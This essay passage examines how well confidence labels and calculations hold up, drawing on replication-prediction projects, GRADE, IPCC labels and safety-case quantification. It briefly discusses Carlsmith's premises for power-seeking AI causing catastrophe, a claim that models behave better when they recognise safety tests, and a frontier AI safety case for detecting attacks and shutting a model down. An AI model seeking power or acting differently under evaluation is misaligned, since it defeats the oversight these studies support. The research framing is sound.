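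### Two ways to get scores from people

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used structured group deliberation. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes its four steps as investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each member of a small group, typically four to seven people, reads the claim and the paper, then privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the chance that the claim will replicate, with reasons. The group sees everyone's answers and discusses them. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and a formula combines the second estimates into the claim's score.

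Members never have to agree on a number, which should limit groupthink. Asking for bounds should reduce overconfidence by prompting people to consider how they could be wrong. In workshops, assessing a claim took less than half an hour on average.

Replication Markets used surveys with rewards and a prediction market, in which participants traded contracts tied to the replication results. If a contract that pays $1 when a claim replicates trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively give the claim about a 70 percent chance of replicating. The project used this price as the claim's score. A market needs many people who trade repeatedly, whereas repliCATS could give a claim to a single group. The repliCATS groups also wrote down their reasons, which an editor of a claim graph could turn into supporting claims or tensions.

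### How the human scores did

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al.) tested both methods against 37 independent replications with high statistical power, meaning they were very likely to detect a real effect of the expected size. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the same measure as the AUROC in the earlier examples. An analyst draws the curve by first accepting only the claims with the highest scores, then gradually lowering the cutoff. At each cutoff, the analyst plots the share of replicating claims accepted against the share of failing claims accepted. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random scores. An AUC of 0.76 means that in about three quarters of random pairs of one replicating and one failing claim, the replicating claim has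 the higher score.

AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well the scores rank claims that replicated above claims that failed. Suppose three claims that replicated have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, and two that failed have scores of 0.55 and 0.3. The replicated claim has the higher score in five of the six pairs that match a replicated claim with a failed one, so the AUC is 0.83. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but all five scores are now below 0.5, so every claim is predicted to fail. Scores with a good AUC can help a funder decide which of two claims to trust more, but a good AUC doesn't show that claims labeled 0.8 hold up 80 percent of the time.

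A simpler measure is the share of claims whose score was on the correct side of 50 percent. The median share was 73 percent for the markets and 68 percent for deliberation. With 37 claims, that is a difference of about two claims, and chance alone could move either figure by around 14 points in either direction. If half the claims replicated, always giving the same answer would have been right half the time. Both methods seem to have done better than that, but the test is too small to show which is more accurate.

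The best variants did slightly better, at 76 percent for the markets and 78 percent for deliberation, but the medians are a safer guide. The dataset paper *repliCATS-SCORE* describes 38 formulas for combining the group members' estimates. That is more formulas than outcomes, so at least one was likely to score well by luck.

#### Why an early test looked better

The deliberation method had seemed much more accurate in its validation study, where it classified 84 percent of claims correctly and had an AUC of 0.94. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the study, a 2019 workshop in Rotterdam where five groups of five people judged 25 claims that earlier projects had tried to replicate. The replication results were public, so the researchers left out ten claims that had received media attention and asked participants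 to stay out of the discussion if they were confident they knew an outcome.

Despite these precautions, Fraser and colleagues expected participants to know some of the results. Most of the claims also came from psychology, as did most people at the conference that hosted the workshop, so participants may have understood these papers unusually well. Anyone who tests a claim graph by asking editors to label questions that have already been settled will have the same problem.

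Other studies suggest that accuracy varies by field. Fraser and colleagues report that the accuracy of earlier forecasts ranged from 61 percent in experimental economics to 86 percent for experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which 73 percent of experts' forecasts about five preclinical cancer studies predicted success, but none of the five replicated.

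The best comparison for AI safety may be research on COVID-19, which also moved quickly and relied on preprints. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared participants' predictions with the results of 29 high-powered replications. Experienced participants classified 61 percent of claims correctly and beginners 69 percent. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting success every time would have been 66 percent accurate. The participants' estimates correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners, neither statistically significant). The researchers concluded that both groups could probably do better than chance, which is an easier standard than doing better than someone who knows only how often claims in the field replicate.

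Some people judge claims better than others, but they are hard to identify in advance. Wintle and colleagues found that people who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgments. The researchers also cite evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. An editor choosing whom to ask for labels should therefore give more weight to people's reasons than to their confidence.

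### Scores from machines

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems that SCORE also tested, including a prediction market whose traders were bots. The systems were designed to predict experts' assessments, using a large set of human judgments and a limited set of replication outcomes. The distribution of their scores was modestly similar to that of human scores, but the scores didn't separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A system can learn that experts give most claims middling scores without learning which claims deserve higher ones. Labels can therefore resemble an expert's without predicting which claims hold up, which is a reason to be cautious about the AI-written percentages that Ozzie Gooen warned of on Longterm Wiki.

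The Center for Open Science then ran the public competition whose last round was the earlier example of Brier scoring. The full results show how unstable machine performance was. As before, the benchmark is 0.25, the Brier score for answering 50 percent every time.

| Round | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims | Share that replicated | Replication rate of top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
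| 1 | 0 of 10 | 132 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | 130 | 55% | About 45 points |
| 3 | 8 of 15 | 41 | 46% | 32 points |

Teams in the second round could train their systems on the first round's outcomes, and both calibration and discrimination improved. The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behavior, and fewer of them replicated. COS suggests the teams may have anchored their predictions to the earlier, higher replication rates.

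Anchoring can explain only part of the decline. If a set of predictions is right on average, raising every one by ten percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier score. This could raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but it doesn't explain the wide spread of scores in the third round. The shift is also too small to explain why the most confident predictions fell so far short.

These figures also somewhat overstate how well the teams can predict, because the Center for Open Science (COS) reports only each team's best-scoring model, which nobody can identify in advance. Before the last round, COS wrote that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research. A claim graph for AI safety could have a similar anchoring problem if its editors or software learned typical success rates from one generation of models and applied them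 to the next.

### Grades for medical evidence

The scores in SCORE were new, but medicine has used a common grading system, GRADE, for years. It rates the certainty of all the evidence on a given outcome, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low. According to SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence*, evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies generally starts with a low one.

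Reviewers then look for reasons to lower the grade. Cochrane lists five: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (for example, from a different group of patients), imprecise estimates, and publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Some strengths can also raise the grade.

Doctors and patients would expect a highly graded estimate to change little as new studies appear. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans et al., 2015) tested this with a US version of GRADE. The team divided the evidence from 37 Cochrane reports chronologically into 160 partial collections, each containing only the studies available by a certain date. Pairs of professional reviewers graded each collection, and the team checked whether its estimate remained stable as later studies were added.

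In a survey, 208 experts expected at least 86 percent of high-graded estimates to remain stable. The actual share was 71 to 76 percent, depending on the definition of stability. For the lowest grade, the experts expected no more than 33 percent to remain stable, but 54 percent did by the strictest definition. The C index, equivalent here to AUC, was only 0.56 to 0.58. The reviewers also agreed only moderately (reliability of 0.56), so part of the problem may be that two people can give the same evidence different grades.

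The result for high grades is weak evidence because only 17 collections received the top grade. Of these, 12 or 13 remained stable, and two or three more would have been enough to meet the experts' expectations. The choice of reports may also have made the low grades look too pessimistic. Gartlehner and colleagues used only reports in which the evidence eventually earned a high grade. Early and weak studies are more likely to have pointed in the right direction on such topics than on topics where the evidence never became strong.

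A later study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem. It compared the original and updated versions of 150 Cochrane reviews and counted how often the main result kept both its direction and its statistical significance.

| Original grade | Reviews | Result unchanged after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
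| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The top grade was clearly informative in this sample, but the other three did little to separate stable results from unstable ones. The counts give an AUC of about 0.60, close to Gartlehner and colleagues' figure. So GRADE seems to identify a small group of reliable findings better than it ranks the rest. For a claim graph, two labels such as "well established" and "not yet" might convey most of what readers can safely use, whereas a scale from 0 to 100 would suggest distinctions that the editors can't reliably make.

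Both studies measured stability, which isn't the same as truth. If every trial of a drug shares a flaw, the combined estimate can remain stable for years and still be wrong. An estimate based on very weak evidence can also seem stable because the updates added little new data.

### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates its confidence in a finding separately from the probability of an outcome. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much agreement there is. For outcomes it can quantify, the IPCC also uses a likelihood scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

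An IPCC statement can have both a likelihood and a confidence level. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) cites a 2013 statement in which the IPCC had high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The likelihood resembles a claim graph's probability label, and the confidence resembles its label for the quality of evidence.

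In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "very high confidence" meant at least 9 in 10. In its 2010 guidance, the IPCC dropped those odds and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically." Researchers can still check whether findings with higher confidence labels hold up more often, but they no longer have a stated rate for each label to compare the results with.

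Likelihoods have numbers attached, but they are hard to score too. Dethier shows that some come from classical statistics, which measures how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were false, while others come from Bayesian statistics, which gives the probability of the hypothesis itself. The IPCC has combined the two in one estimate of human-caused warming. It took 90 percent intervals from three studies, chose a range that covered all of them, and called this wider range "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 percent. If such ranges contained the true value nine times in ten, the result might reflect deliberate caution rather than bad calibration. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which adopts the IPCC's terms, also describes the boundaries between likelihood levels as "fuzzy".

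#### The IPCC's record

Nobody appears to have tested the stability of the IPCC's labels the way Gartlehner and colleagues tested GRADE, so the evidence comes from individual cases. One of the most important claims held up well. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) recounts that in 2013 the panel called it "extremely likely" that humans were the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century, and that by 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal.

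The IPCC's 2007 assessment made a well-known error when it called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high". The next sentence in the assessment said the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, traced the error. One reviewer had pointed out the contradiction and another had cited research on growing glaciers, but the IPCC kept the statement, which relied on a report by the conservation group WWF. The label reflected neither the weak source nor the reviewers' objections. A claim graph could have recorded both as tensions.

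The council found a broader problem with labels on vague claims. According to the statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, it criticized the use of "high confidence" for statements with little evidence, such as one that crop yields in Africa might fall by up to 50 percent. Almost any decline would fit that wording. Footprint News reports that the council noted authors could attach high confidence to vague statements because they were difficult to refute. A claim graph that rewarded editors for being right would also encourage vague, high-confidence claims unless it required claims to be specific.

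*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) notes that the IPCC's final reports largely omit findings rated "very low confidence", so researchers can't easily check whether those findings would have failed more often. The IPCC may also lean toward caution on extreme outcomes. In *Has the IPCC overestimated climate change impacts?*, a fact check for the website Skeptical Science, Park (2025) concludes that the IPCC's mid-range forecasts have been accurate but that it often understated high-end risks, including sea-level rise.

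A proper study of which claims hold up is becoming more practical. A volunteer project called Semantic Climate is turning the IPCC's reports into a knowledge graph, and *ClimateCause* (2026) took 75 statements about causes from it, each with a confidence label. Researchers could match labeled statements from one assessment with their successors in the next and count how many held up at each confidence level.

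### What carries over to AI safety

The results from SCORE suggest that groups of people can sort claims somewhat better than chance, provided that somebody eventually checks them. In AI safety, such checks may be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to break the result) of its central claim.

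Ten papers can't establish a rate for the whole field. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 27.8 percent. Navaie coded all the papers alone, so nobody has checked the coding. The pilot also looked only for verification cited in the papers themselves, so it would miss a replication that another team published later. The larger study will use two coders and cover at least 30 papers, but it would need to search for later work to find such replications.

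A limitations section gives an editor reasons to lower a claim's confidence, but it doesn't provide an outcome to score the label against. Outcomes were scarce even in SCORE, which had DARPA funding and hundreds of researchers. It sampled 3,900 papers, but the main test of the human scores used only 37 replications.

AI safety has an advantage here because experiments on open models don't require recruiting new human subjects. The revised version of claim B, that models behave better when they recognize a safety test, is a good candidate for replication. A funder could collect 50 published claims of this kind, ask several groups to label them, and pay independent teams to rerun the experiments within a few months. The claims would have to be recent enough that nobody already knew whether they replicated, and the teams would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a successful replication.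 To show that their labels were useful, the groups should have to predict the results better than a forecaster who gives every claim the average replication rate.

The teams would also need to decide which models to test. If a result on Qwen3-32B holds for new prompts on the same model, it has replicated. If it fails on a newer model, the original claim might still be true of Qwen3-32B, but a reader who wants to know about current systems needs the newer result. A claim graph should therefore list the claim about Qwen3-32B and the claim about newer models separately, each with its own label, so that readers don't mistake high confidence in the first for high confidence in the second.

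Many of the field's most important claims can't be tested this way. Navaie points out that safety researchers often need to show that something won't happen, even when people or the model itself try to make it happen. Passing tests is only limited evidence of this. A model with a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically on each use would still pass 3,000 independent tests about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). So a perfect record on 3,000 tests doesn't rule out a failure rate that would be disastrous across millions of uses. If claim C is right that tests understate misbehavior, the record is even weaker evidence.

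Claims about a future catastrophe can't be checked against past outcomes, and a good record on near-term forecasts doesn't show that someone's 5 percent estimate of the risk of extinction is well calibrated. Editors could follow the IPCC and label the quality of the evidence separately from the probability, then test whether better-supported conclusions change less as new studies appear. But a conclusion that advanced AI will remain under control could stay unchanged through years of new studies and still turn out to be false.

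## Can confidence be carried from one claim to another?

In a list of labeled claims, each label applies only to its own claim. A claim graph also links the claims, so if the premises of an argument have probabilities, software might calculate a probability for the conclusion and revise it whenever a premise changes. The calculation is easy once somebody has recorded how the premises depend on each other, but support links don't contain that information.

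Suppose a conclusion follows if five premises are all true, and an editor gives each premise a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others, the chance that all five are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the editor doesn't know how the premises are related, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. Each premise has a 20 percent chance of being false. If they are all false in the same circumstances, for instance because they rest on one shared assumption, then all five are true 80 percent of the time. If no two are ever false together, the five 20 percent chances add up to 100 percent, so one premise is always false.

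Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is the lowest of the premises' probabilities. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, where each doubt is 1 minus a premise's probability, or 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1. The range narrows as the labels approach 1. If five premises are each labeled 0.98, the probability that all of them are true is between 0.90 and 0.98, so it hardly matters how they depend on each other. However, few disputed claims in AI safety deserve a label as high as 0.98.

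A false premise removes one reason to believe a conclusion, but the conclusion might still be true for another reason. So even when every confidence label is right, multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only a minimum for the probability of the conclusion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A similar problem arises when several sources support one claim. Say an editor gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of one to four. The editor then reads three posts that each seem to favor the claim four to one, meaning that the evidence in each is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If the posts report independent evidence, the editor multiplies the odds by four three times:

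1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of sixteen to one are a probability of 94 percent. But if all three posts discuss the same study, the editor should multiply by four only once, which gives even odds, or a probability of 50 percent.

A claim graph can easily count the same finding more than once. A finding can appear in a paper, a blog post about the paper and a wiki page that cites the post, and each could become a separate node with its own support link. A graph can prevent this if every node links back to the study behind it and the software counts each study once. Partial overlap is harder to handle. Two experiments by different teams may use the same model or the same set of prompts, and someone then has to judge how much the second adds to the first.

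*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much combined confidence can depend on whether lines of support address the same doubts. In one example, two lines of support would each justify 49 percent confidence in a claim. Together they justify 74 percent if they are independent, but as little as 49 percent if they address the same doubts and as much as 98 percent if they address entirely different ones.

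### Carlsmith's six premises

The calculation AI safety researchers know best is probably the one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which MTAIR's small quantitative model is based on. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
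| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

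Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Because each probability already assumes the earlier premises, the multiplication is valid even though the premises are related.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Moderate changes to the premises can produce an increase of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points and leaving the sixth alone gives 12 percent. The note doesn't list new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. The original estimate was also sensitive to the figures chosen, ranging from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises.

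The argument also shows why updating one label may not be enough. A reader who is now certain of the first premise could raise its label from 65 to 100 percent, which brings the total to 7.9 percent. But Carlsmith put the third premise as low as 40 percent partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If the systems arrive much earlier, that reason is weaker and the third number should rise too. Software would miss that change and get the total wrong unless somebody had recorded that the third number depends on timing.

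### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

A common objection to estimates like this one is that dividing an event into stages makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Six stages with an average probability of about 52 percent produce Silver's figure.

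This can happen in three ways. One is that people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that anyone considering a later stage has to imagine that every earlier stage has succeeded. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than forecasters thought at the start. In the five-premise example, if the truth of the earlier premises makes each later one 95 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.65, about twice the figure for independent premises.

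People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. If the right probability for each of ten stages is 0.98, the combined probability is 0.82, but someone who never goes above 0.9 will calculate at most 0.35. Finally, the event might happen by a route that skips one of the stages.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems. He called his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of the premises are false, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. To check whether the number of stages lowered the estimate, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also multiply to about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that using six stages did not lower the estimate, since he already knew the earlier answer and doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

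The shorter version's estimate is also slightly inconsistent with the original's. The shorter version drops the premise about incentives, so it must be at least as likely as the original. But before rounding, it comes to 4.6 percent and the original to 5.1. Carlsmith treated differences this small as noise, which is reasonable for one person's rough estimate.

Defenders of multi-stage estimates reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is a basic rule of probability, so any error must come from the numbers people put in. When Yudkowsky criticized Kaufman's multi-stage estimate of the chance that cryonics (preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them) would work, Kaufman answered that its probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith adds that some events do require many things to go a certain way, and that an argument with few premises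 can hide those requirements inside a single premise.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite error, in which people inflate an estimate by listing many alternative routes to an event. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads to the event is 65 percent. If the correct figure for each route is 3 percent, the combined chance is only 26 percent. A map of AI risk could therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on whether its author thought mainly about the steps a disaster requires or about the different ways one could happen.

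### What the formal methods need

A Bayesian network can represent dependence properly. Its nodes are claims or events, and an arrow from one node to another shows that the second depends directly on the first. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' values. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* uses the standard example of wet grass, which has two parents, rain and a sprinkler. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler is on, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone, and 0.01 with neither.

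A claim with two yes-or-no parents needs four entries in its probability table, and each further parent doubles the number. Five parents require 2⁵ = 32 entries, and ten require 1,024. If each of the five parents had five possible grades, from very low to very high, the table would cover 3,125 combinations. Carlsmith needed only six numbers because each premise's probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. A network in which each of the six premises could depend on all the earlier ones, whether true or false, would need 63 numbers.

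One shortcut, the "noisy-or" rule, gives each parent its own chance of making the claim true and assumes that the parents act independently. A claim with five parents then needs five numbers instead of 32, but the assumption may be false in just the cases where dependence matters.

This work lets a network avoid double counting. Three posts that draw on one study become three nodes with a common parent, and the software calculates how little the second and third posts add. But converting a claim graph into a network requires fresh judgment because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a structured argument doesn't record how its premises depend on each other. Systems such as Meyer's, which try to extract networks from text automatically, face the same difficulty.

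A single label of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that it is missing. Belief functions, from a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguish these cases by letting an editor divide a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either". If the editor assigns 0.5 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and 0.3 to "could be either", the belief in the claim is 0.5 and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.8.

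The method therefore needs three numbers for each source and a rule for combining sources. Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent, so it too can double count shared evidence. It also discards the part of the evidence on which sources contradict each other and scales up the rest. Suppose one source assigns 0.9 to "true", another assigns 0.9 to "false", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The rule gives about 0.47 to each side and 0.05 to "could be either". This looks like a well-studied claim with evenly balanced evidence, but a claim graph should mark such a serious conflict as a tension. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and an editor would have to choose one.

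Argumentation semantics need the least information. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung described how to decide which arguments to accept when some attack others. An argument is acceptable if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Later versions give each claim a starting score and adjust it according to the strength of its supporters and attackers. A rule known as DF-QuAD works like this for a claim that starts at 0.5, with supporters at 0.6 and 0.5 and an attacker at 0.4:

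- Combined support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.
- Subtracting the attacker's 0.4 leaves net support of 0.4.
- The claim moves 40 percent of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.7.

An editor could run this on an ordinary claim graph, since it needs only starting scores and links marked as support or attack. But the 0.7 measures strength within the graph and is not a probability, so there is no reason to expect seven in ten such claims to be true until someone has compared the scores with outcomes. The formula for combined support also treats supporters as independent, so three posts about one study would again count three times.

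### What engineers learned from safety cases

Engineers have tried to solve this problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case resembles a claim graph with a single main conclusion, and regulators need to decide how much confidence it justifies.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating that confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Where possible, the researchers reproduced an example published with the method, then changed some of the inputs to see whether the answer remained believable. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. The other three can't be said to have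 passed, because two had no worked example the researchers could replicate and the third's example was unsuitable.

One counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. In the original example, 85 percent confidence that the list was complete led to 89.5 percent confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway found that raising confidence in the list to 99.9 percent increased confidence in safety only to 90.0 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4 percent. The calculation would therefore support trusting the system even if a reader was almost sure that the engineers had missed a hazard.

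Another example shows why splitting and merging claims is risky. An argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with one of them was very poor. The method rated the whole argument acceptable, with a sufficiency score of 0.77. When the researchers merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08 and the argument became unacceptable. Scores in a claim graph could also change when an editor splits a claim the way Zhuang and Aranguri's result split claim B.

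These counterexamples don't show how often the methods fail, because the researchers were looking for failures. But the researchers also found little evidence that the methods work. In the main experiment they describe, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The students' answers typically differed from the formula's by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, and from their own earlier answers to the same question by almost as much. The developers had used the same data to set the formula's parameters, so the result may overstate its accuracy.

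#### A safety case for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The method requires the argument to pass a logical check and a search for objections before anyone calculates a probability.

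The researchers examined the part of a safety case which argues that, if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. These steps and their supporting assumptions made up seven components, and the researchers gave each an invented probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gave 0.17. Adding up the doubts, which is the same as taking the lower Fréchet bound, gave 0. For either method to reach 95 percent, each of the seven components would need about 99.3 percent confidence. The full safety case has many more components than these seven.

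Finding believable numbers for the components was hard. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections were to prove correct. Repeated runs usually agreed to within a few percentage points, but Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always answered "medium confidence" would also be perfectly repeatable. Some of the objections concerned kinds of attack that nobody had yet seen, so the panel had little to base those estimates on.

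Dependence was another difficulty, since detection, revision and shutdown might rely on the same staff and budget. The formulas also penalized thoroughness. Every additional uncertain claim lowered the total, so a developer could raise its score by writing a less detailed argument. Practitioners seem to share these misgivings. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. One had a positive opinion of quantitative methods and 13 had a negative one.

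The exercise was more useful for comparisons. The researchers calculated that resolving an objection about slow detection might raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving one about managers delaying a shutdown might raise it only to 0.20. These inputs were also invented, but a team with real estimates could use the same calculation to decide what to investigate first, even if it didn't trust the totals.

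An argument can also have flaws that no calculation will reveal. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize the published template that Barrett and colleagues started from. The template goes directly from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues had to write some of the missing reasoning themselves before they could attach numbers to it.

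#### Choosing a formula for each step

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use, because both produce very low totals and largely ignore how the argument works. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its supporting claims are related. The choice can greatly change the resulting confidence. Their example has three supporting claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

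| How the three claims support the conclusion | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about dependence (worst case) | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each makes the next more likely | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | 0.85 |
| Each independently supports the whole conclusion | 0.997 |

Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that multiplying the probabilities was correct after all for the fragment about taking an AI offline. Each step starts only when the previous one has succeeded, so they read the probabilities as already conditional on that success. Multiplying is right only if the people who supplied the numbers also read the claims that way. Yudkowsky raised the same issue about estimates with many stages.

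Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect their method. An argument whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete would fail the logical check, so nobody would calculate its confidence. If someone did, the method would multiply by the confidence in the list, giving 0.09 percent. This is more sensible than 86 percent, but it measures how well the argument supports the conclusion. A system with a worthless list of hazards may still be safe, so a reader who took 0.09 percent as the probability of safety would underestimate it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example with merged claims contrived, since a good argument divides naturally into parts. That may be true of arguments about aircraft, but people who map AI risk often disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins, as the reviewers of Carlsmith's premises did.

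### When to leave the labels alone

Calculating a conclusion's probability makes sense for a short argument whose author has given each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The graph should also trace shared evidence to its source, and each link should specify whether a premise is necessary or one of several independent reasons. Few existing maps meet these conditions. The arrows in Cottier and Shah's diagram could mean either support or dependence, so no single formula would suit all of them.

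When an editor doesn't know how the premises depend on each other, they can start with the bounds on the probability that all are true, which need no extra information. If two necessary premises have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the chance that both are true is between 0.3 and 0.6. A funder who would support a project at any probability above 0.2 doesn't need a more precise estimate. For five premises at 0.8, the bounds are 0 and 0.8, a range too wide to help with most decisions. Publishing the product of the five probabilities, 0.33, would hide that uncertainty.

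Labels that aren't probabilities shouldn't be used to calculate a conclusion's probability. If studies of one premise are "moderate" in quality and 60 percent of experts accept another, multiplying those labels won't give the probability that the conclusion is true.

In these cases it is better to judge the conclusion directly and give it its own label, as with the 0.6 for claim C. The links are still useful because software can follow them to alert a conclusion's editor when a premise changes. The editor then decides on the new number. Where a calculation is possible, the editor can show its result beside the direct judgment. A large gap means the argument omits something the editor is relying on, or the editor hasn't taken in what the premises imply.

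## Do maps and labels improve readers' judgment?

An accurate claim graph can still fail to help the people who use it. The evidence that it would help comes from studies of three separate benefits. A course in argument mapping may improve people's general reasoning. Working with a map may help them answer the particular question it covers. Seeing a confidence label may bring their confidence closer to what the evidence supports. A claim graph would mostly have to provide the last two benefits, since few readers will take a course before using the graph.

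### Training in argument mapping

Students who spend a semester mapping arguments seem to reason better afterward. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students drew the arguments in philosophy papers as trees of claims, reasons and objections. They worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and got individual feedback every week. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted a place but couldn't get one.

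Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and comparison students got 0.5 more. This gap of 2.1 questions is an effect size of 0.71, meaning that it is 0.71 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much improvement varied between students. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. However, the seminar students had started 1.5 questions lower, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to 1.5 questions.

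Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, and the comparison students had no intensive training in analyzing arguments. Much of the gain could therefore have come from practice and feedback rather than the diagrams.

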